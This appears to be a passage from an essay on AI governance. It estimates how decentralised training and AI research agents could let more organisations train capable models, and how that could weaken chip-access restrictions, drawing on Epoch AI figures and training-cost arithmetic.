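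Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B, a decentralised model. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and that decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubts that they will, because the organisers would have to attract an enormous amount of hardware. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. A network with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could reach roughly 3e27 FLOP.

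Decentralised training would let more groups train a model, but it would not reduce the number of operations required and might increase it. Epoch AI estimates, by rough extrapolation, that 10,000 separate participants would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to get the same result. Kryś and colleagues also expect the leading companies to adopt any of these methods that prove useful. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches how one company could spread a ten-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites.

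The methods could still weaken Cottier's policy of restricting access to chips, because governments can find a few enormous data centres much more easily than thousands of small ones. For now, this matters for models about as capable as those of 2023.

### AI systems do the research and engineering

AI systems that could keep thousands of chips working together and guess a leading developer's unpublished methods would give any rich organisation the expertise it lacks.

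AI agents can already do much of the engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the agents' judgement was weaker than their programming. Weak judgement hinders replication less than original research, because a replicator already knows that the goal is achievable and can measure progress towards it.

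Latent.Space's reviewers were more impressed with Astra. They found that it could choose and train models, label data, read logs, and deploy and debug whole systems, and called it a fully capable AI engineer. Their review covers their own everyday tasks. Neither they nor Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could manage a months-long run on thousands of chips through machine failures and unstable training, both of which Meta faced with OPT-175B.

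Even excellent agents would leave most of the bill unpaid. Staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied, so free labour would at most about halve it. Agents could also reduce waste. In the earlier estimates for a run of 5e26 FLOP, the team of four needed $4.2 billion of compute at the lower price. If agents made the team as efficient as a leading laboratory, its multiplier for experiments and failed runs would fall from 5 to 2 and its utilisation would rise from 0.3 to 0.5. At 63% of the $400 million rental price, it would then need

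2 × 0.63 × $400 million ÷ 0.5 ≈ $1 billion

The compute would still cost about $250 million even if no runs failed and the chips ran at their full theoretical speed. The agents would also need their own chips.

The effect on the number of capable organisations could be much larger. By the earlier rough estimates, a few hundred companies could pay for a project of this size, but only 10 to 20 organisations also have the chips and the researchers. Agents could do the researchers' work. If they could also work out from a few published hints which methods succeed, they might save a follower much of the exploration that takes up most of a leader's research compute. The limit would then be the supply of chips, which Cottier wanted governments to restrict.

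The lag would not necessarily get shorter. The leading developers would have the same agents, probably sooner, and more chips to run them on, so their models would presumably improve faster too.
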